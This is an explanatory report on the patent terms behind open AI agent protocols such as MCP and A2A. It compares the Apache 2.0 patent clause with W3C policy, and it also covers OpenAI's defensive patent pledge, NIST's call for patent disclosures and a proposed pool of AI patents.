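The applications behind the IETF notices should become public over about the next 15 months, if the applicants proceed and do not ask for secrecy. Goswami's is due by the end of February 2027, Nivalto's in June and Emerson's in August, while Reece's and Wei's could remain secret until early 2028. If the WIMSE group finishes its document before then, it will not have seen all of the claims.

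## The patent terms of open AI agent protocols

The two main agent protocols are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), for tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), for communication between agents. Companies developed both outside the IETF, so the IETF's disclosure rules do not apply to that work. Both use the Apache License 2.0, a free software licence with a patent clause. The clause binds only contributors to a protocol, so it does not cover most members of the foundation that hosts the protocol or anyone outside the foundation.

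### One foundation for both protocols

Anthropic, which created MCP, donated it in December 2025 to the new Agentic AI Foundation. Anthropic founded the foundation with OpenAI and the payments company Block within the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts free software projects. By then there were more than 10,000 public MCP servers, and developers were downloading the Python and TypeScript software kits more than 97 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*.

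The foundation's board decides on money, members and new projects, while the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) control the protocol itself. Maintainers hold their positions as individuals under MCP's governance rules, which reserve no seats for companies.

Google created A2A and later gave it to the Linux Foundation. A March 2026 copy of A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Governance* gives eight companies a seat each on the steering committee. Version 1.0 of the protocol, released the same month, added signed agent cards, which help one agent verify another's identity before giving it work. In August 2026, Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) announced that A2A was moving to the same foundation as MCP. The foundation had 305 member organisations by October, according to Agentic AI Foundation (2026).

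The foundation argues that shared governance keeps developers from depending on one company's product decisions. But a company can give up control of a protocol and keep its patents, so developers have to read the licence to find out which patent rights they receive.

### The Apache patent clause

Section 3 of the licence, quoted in End Software Patents' *Patent clauses in software licences*, gives every user a free, worldwide patent licence from "each Contributor", meaning anyone whose material the project accepts. An employer is the contributor when an engineer submits code on its behalf, but it has probably granted nothing if the engineer submits the code privately, because contributors can license only patents they have the right to license. Developers may therefore need to know whether an MCP maintainer wrote a contribution for an employer or privately.

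The grant covers only patent claims that the contribution necessarily infringes, alone or in combination with the work to which the contributor submitted it. Suppose a company called Acme adds a step to MCP that asks the user to confirm a payment, and Acme has a patent on confirming a payment and then issuing a signed receipt. If MCP already issued signed receipts when Acme contributed, Acme has licensed the patent, because the combination infringes it. The grant does not cover the patent if somebody else adds receipts a year later.

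The Apache Software Foundation, which wrote the licence, uses a matching clause in its contributor agreement. Its *ASF CLA FAQ* says that later contributions by others do not extend the grant to more of a contributor's patent claims. However, the grant does extend to a patent the contributor acquires later, if it would have covered that patent had the contributor owned it when it contributed.

The word "combination" is still ambiguous. ygrex908 (2023) pointed out in *The ambiguous scope of the Apache License 2.0 patent grant* that it could mean either a narrow grant or one that covers the whole program as it stood when the contributor added to it. Under the wider reading, Acme would also license a patent on an unrelated feature that was already in MCP. The narrower reading fits the words better, because a contribution plays no part in the infringement if the program infringed just as much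 without it.

Anyone who files a lawsuit or counterclaim alleging that the licensed work infringes a patent loses their patent licences for the work on the day of filing, but may continue to copy the code. This discourages lawsuits only by people who use the work and need the contributors' patents, so it does not deter a firm that owns patents but makes no products.

### MCP's move from the MIT licence

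MCP originally used the MIT licence, which does not mention patents. A lawyer can argue that permission to "use" software implies permission to use the patents it needs. In *Standards, Patents, Open Source*, the licensing specialist kemitchell accepts that this argument can be made but considers explicit permission better.

The project began changing its licence in January 2026, a month after the donation. Under the notice quoted in koic's *MCPがApache 2.0へのライセンス移行を開始した*, all new code and specification text is licensed under Apache 2.0. Older contributions move to that licence only if the people who wrote them agree, and the rest stay under MIT.

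Developers now get an express patent grant for new features, and anyone who sues over the Apache-licensed work risks losing that grant. It is harder to tell whether older features come with a patent grant. Debian, which checks the licences of the software it distributes, lists both licences for MCP's Ruby software kit because the project does not mark which licence covers which files. A developer may have to look up who wrote an old feature and ask whether they have granted patent rights.

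### Three patents on one confirmation step

Suppose Acme's confirmation step becomes part of MCP, and two other companies, Birch and Cedar, also turn out to have patents on it. Birch belongs to the foundation but did not help write the step. Cedar has no connection with the foundation or the protocol.

Acme has licensed its patent to people who use the work it contributed to. But MCP's specification and its software kits are separate works. If Acme wrote the specification text and a volunteer wrote the code, then under a literal reading of the licence, users of the code get a patent licence from the volunteer but not from Acme. A court might read the licence more broadly, because a specification is of little use unless people implement it, and Acme had invited them to do so.

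The same problem affects a company that reads the specification and writes its own program from scratch. Rudin (2026), a Microsoft standards lawyer writing in a personal capacity in *Coffee & Standards*, uses A2A as an example. Rudin argues that an open-source licence covers particular code or text, whereas a standards patent commitment covers the technology however someone implements it. If the grant is tied to the contributor's own text or code, Rudin concludes, "the independent implementer has no patent protection at all".

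That may be too absolute, since an implementer could still argue that Acme had implied permission, but it would have to win that argument in court. Building on an official kit is safer, though the kits may be too large for small devices, and some companies write their own code so that they can check every line.

Birch has granted no patent license under the Apache clause, because joining the foundation does not make a company a contributor. Neither MCP's governance rules nor A2A's March document separately requires members to license their patents. Birch can therefore follow the work closely and apply for patents on improvements that it expects the maintainers to need.

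Ericsson was a member when the foundation launched, and its IETF notice leaves it free to charge for an authentication method. If another company contributed a similar method to MCP, Ericsson's membership alone would not oblige it to license its patent rights for free.

Cedar has not granted a patent licence either. If it uses MCP, it might hesitate to sue because it could lose its licence to Acme's patent. It could avoid that risk by suing a company over a program written from scratch, since it might not have to allege that the Apache-licensed work itself infringed.

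Patent claims can also enter a protocol through other standards. MCP's authorisation rules build on OAuth, which the IETF developed. Rudin warns that when one specification requires another, the second one's patent terms apply to that part. If MCP required one of the agent identity methods now before the IETF, its developers would depend on whatever licence the patent holder had offered there.

### What W3C participants owe

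The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) requires much more of the people who write its standards. Everyone who joins a working group agrees to license all their essential patent claims on the group's specification without royalties, even for parts they did not contribute. The licence must be available to anyone in the world, including people who write their own implementation.

A participant can refuse to license a particular patent only by naming it before a deadline. If a group published its first public draft on January 1, 2027, participants would have 150 days, until May 31, to exclude patents that the draft made essential. If a later review draft contained new material, they would have 60 days to exclude patents on that material. A participant could also leave the group within 90 days of the first draft, by April 1, and have no licensing obligations for that specification.

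Participants have more time to exclude unpublished patent applications, but for each one they must either supply its text or identify the part of the specification it affects. The group then knows what it might have to redesign, even if it cannot read the claims.

When someone discloses a patent that may be essential and is not available on W3C terms, the W3C sets up an advisory group, which can recommend designing around the patent, ending the work or, as a last resort, accepting other licence terms. The W3C does not approve a standard if it knows of an essential patent claim without a royalty-free licence, unless it has accepted other terms for that claim.

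| Who owns the patent | Apache 2.0, as MCP and A2A use it | W3C policy |
|---|---|---|
| The company that contributed the feature | Licensed for the work it contributed to; doubtful for a fresh implementation | Licensed for any implementation, unless excluded in time |
| A participant who did not contribute the feature | Not licensed, except perhaps on the wide reading of "combination" | Licensed for any implementation, unless excluded in time |
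| A member who takes no part in the work | Not licensed | Not licensed |
| An outsider | Not licensed | Not licensed |

The W3C rules would cover Birch only if it joined the working group, because consortium membership alone creates no duty to license. They would not cover Cedar at all. W3C (2003) therefore told its groups to think very carefully before including contributions from people who had made no licensing commitment.

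The promise also excludes technology that a specification merely incorporates by reference, so it would not solve MCP's problem with borrowed standards. Patent holders may restrict the licence to what the specification requires, so a developer who changed the protocol could lose it. The free software projects objected to Sender ID partly for this reason.

The Joint Development Foundation, which is affiliated with the Linux Foundation, offers a ready-made legal structure for groups that write specifications. Each working group selects its patent terms in its charter, and one option follows the W3C policy. Two groups may have made different promises, so an implementer has to read each group's charter.

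Working on MCP or A2A does not bind members to either policy. MCP is legally part of LF Projects, a Linux Foundation company for software projects, and MCP's rules specify the Apache 2.0 licence. A company such as Google may have to grant royalty-free licences because of its work in a W3C group, but those licences cover that group's specification, not A2A.

### Could the projects adopt stronger terms?

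The MCP project could change its terms without moving to another organisation. Its lead maintainers would have to propose the change, two-thirds of the core maintainers would have to approve it, and LF Projects would have to agree. Rudin recommends the Community Specification License, a standard set of terms for small projects that do not want to set up an organisation.

Persuading companies to sign would be harder. A lawyer at a company with thousands of patents can check one contribution fairly easily, but before promising anything about the whole specification, the lawyer would have to follow everyone else's contributions too. Some companies might stop taking part, and the project would lose their engineers and any chance of a promise from them. W3C's exclusion periods reduce this risk by letting a company keep a valuable patent and stay in the group, as long as it tells the others.

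The weaker terms have not prevented adoption so far. More than 150 organisations back A2A, and Rudin recalls that the press and partners praised its release without raising patent concerns. He also expects most patent promises about standards will never come before a court. This is good evidence that Apache 2.0 is enough to get a protocol started, but much weaker evidence about the risk of hold-up once companies depend on the protocol.

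### Pledges by AI developers

OpenAI promised on October 11, 2024 to use its patents only defensively. This pledge could fill some of the gap left by the Apache licence, because it applies even to features OpenAI did not contribute. But under OpenAI's *Our approach to patents* (2025), the promise lasts only while the other party does not threaten or assert a claim, start a proceeding, help someone else do so, or "engage in activities that harm us or our users".

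OpenAI does not define harm. A competitor that takes its customers harms it in the ordinary sense, and so might a researcher who publishes a way to make its agents ignore their limits. The exception for claims also covers more than patent claims, so a publisher that sued OpenAI over copyright might lose the protection. The law firm MBHB considers the exceptions so broad that OpenAI promises less than it appears to (*OpenAI’s patent licensing “promise” is not what it seems*, 2024).

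It is also unclear whether a developer could enforce the pledge. The academic article *OpenAI’s patent pledge* finds that the pledge's broad conditions and lack of clear time limits make it hard for others to rely on. The pledge does not mention what would happen if OpenAI sold a patent, whereas the IETF's rules are meant to bind the buyer.

The pledge covered few patents when OpenAI made it. Law360's *OpenAI Says It Will Only Use Its Patents 'Defensively'* (2024) cites a count of four granted patents, on training language models and on creating images from text. Law360 also reports that Tesla, which made a similar pledge in 2014, sued a company in 2023 that had already sued a Tesla subsidiary. Tesla's patents in that case were not on the list its pledge covered. OpenAI's pledge has no list, which makes it broader but harder to interpret.

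In 2013, Google promised not to sue developers and users of open-source software over specific patents that it named, unless they attacked it first. The first list had ten patents on a method of processing large amounts of data. The promise would cover a patent on agent permissions only if Google added it to the list. Anthropic's announcement that it was donating MCP does not mention patents.

### NIST's call for patent claims

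NIST published a preliminary draft of guidance on AI and cybersecurity in December 2025. *U.S. National Institute for Standards and Technology Releases Cybersecurity Framework Profile* (Mireles, 2025) reproduces the draft's request for information about essential patents, including pending applications. NIST may ask a patent holder to state that it has no such patents or to promise to license them on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. These assurances must bind later owners of the patents.

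The promised licence may carry a fee, so this procedure alone would not make a mechanism usable in free software. NIST cannot force a patent holder it has no dealings with to answer the request. It also lacks the bargaining power it had over Kyber, because it is not choosing between rival algorithms. Few patents are likely to be essential to the AI guidance, because it describes goals for managing risk that companies can usually meet in several ways.

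### A patent pool for trustworthy AI

*Exploring Patent Pools as a Regulatory Tool for Managing AI-Related Patents* (Kasap, 2026), a study commissioned by the Japan Patent Office, examined automated vehicles and AI medical devices and included interviews with people who work in the field. The interviews suggested that the new AI safety standards will produce far fewer essential patents than telecommunications standards did, because companies can develop their own methods of complying.

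Kasap nevertheless worries about the cost of compliance for small companies, and proposes a patent pool called Building Trustworthy AI. It would collect patents that are useful but not essential, such as those on reducing bias, improving security or letting a person oversee a system. A small medical-device company could then license a package of methods from the pool instead of negotiating with each owner.

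A pool of optional patents creates a competition problem. Suppose two companies own rival methods of detecting bias, and each would cut its price to win a customer. If both put their patents in the pool and stopped licensing them separately, customers would lose those price cuts. Kasap therefore wants independent experts to check that the patents complement each other, and wants owners to remain free to license them outside the pool. The US Justice Department has approved a similar programme for university patents, including some on automated vehicles.

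The need for such a pool is not yet clear. The number of AI patents granted worldwide rose from 3,833 in 2010 to 122,511 in 2023, but Kasap's interviewees said owners generally do not enforce them aggressively. Kasap expects more conflict over physical products such as vehicles, where competitors sell similar ones.

Agent protocols differ from the safety standards in the study because two agents must use the same message format to communicate, whereas a hospital can choose among several ways to test a device for bias. If a protocol requires one format for delegating authority, a patent on that format may be essential, as in telecommunications. A pool would include only the patents of owners who chose to join, and any royalty would be a problem for free MCP kits.
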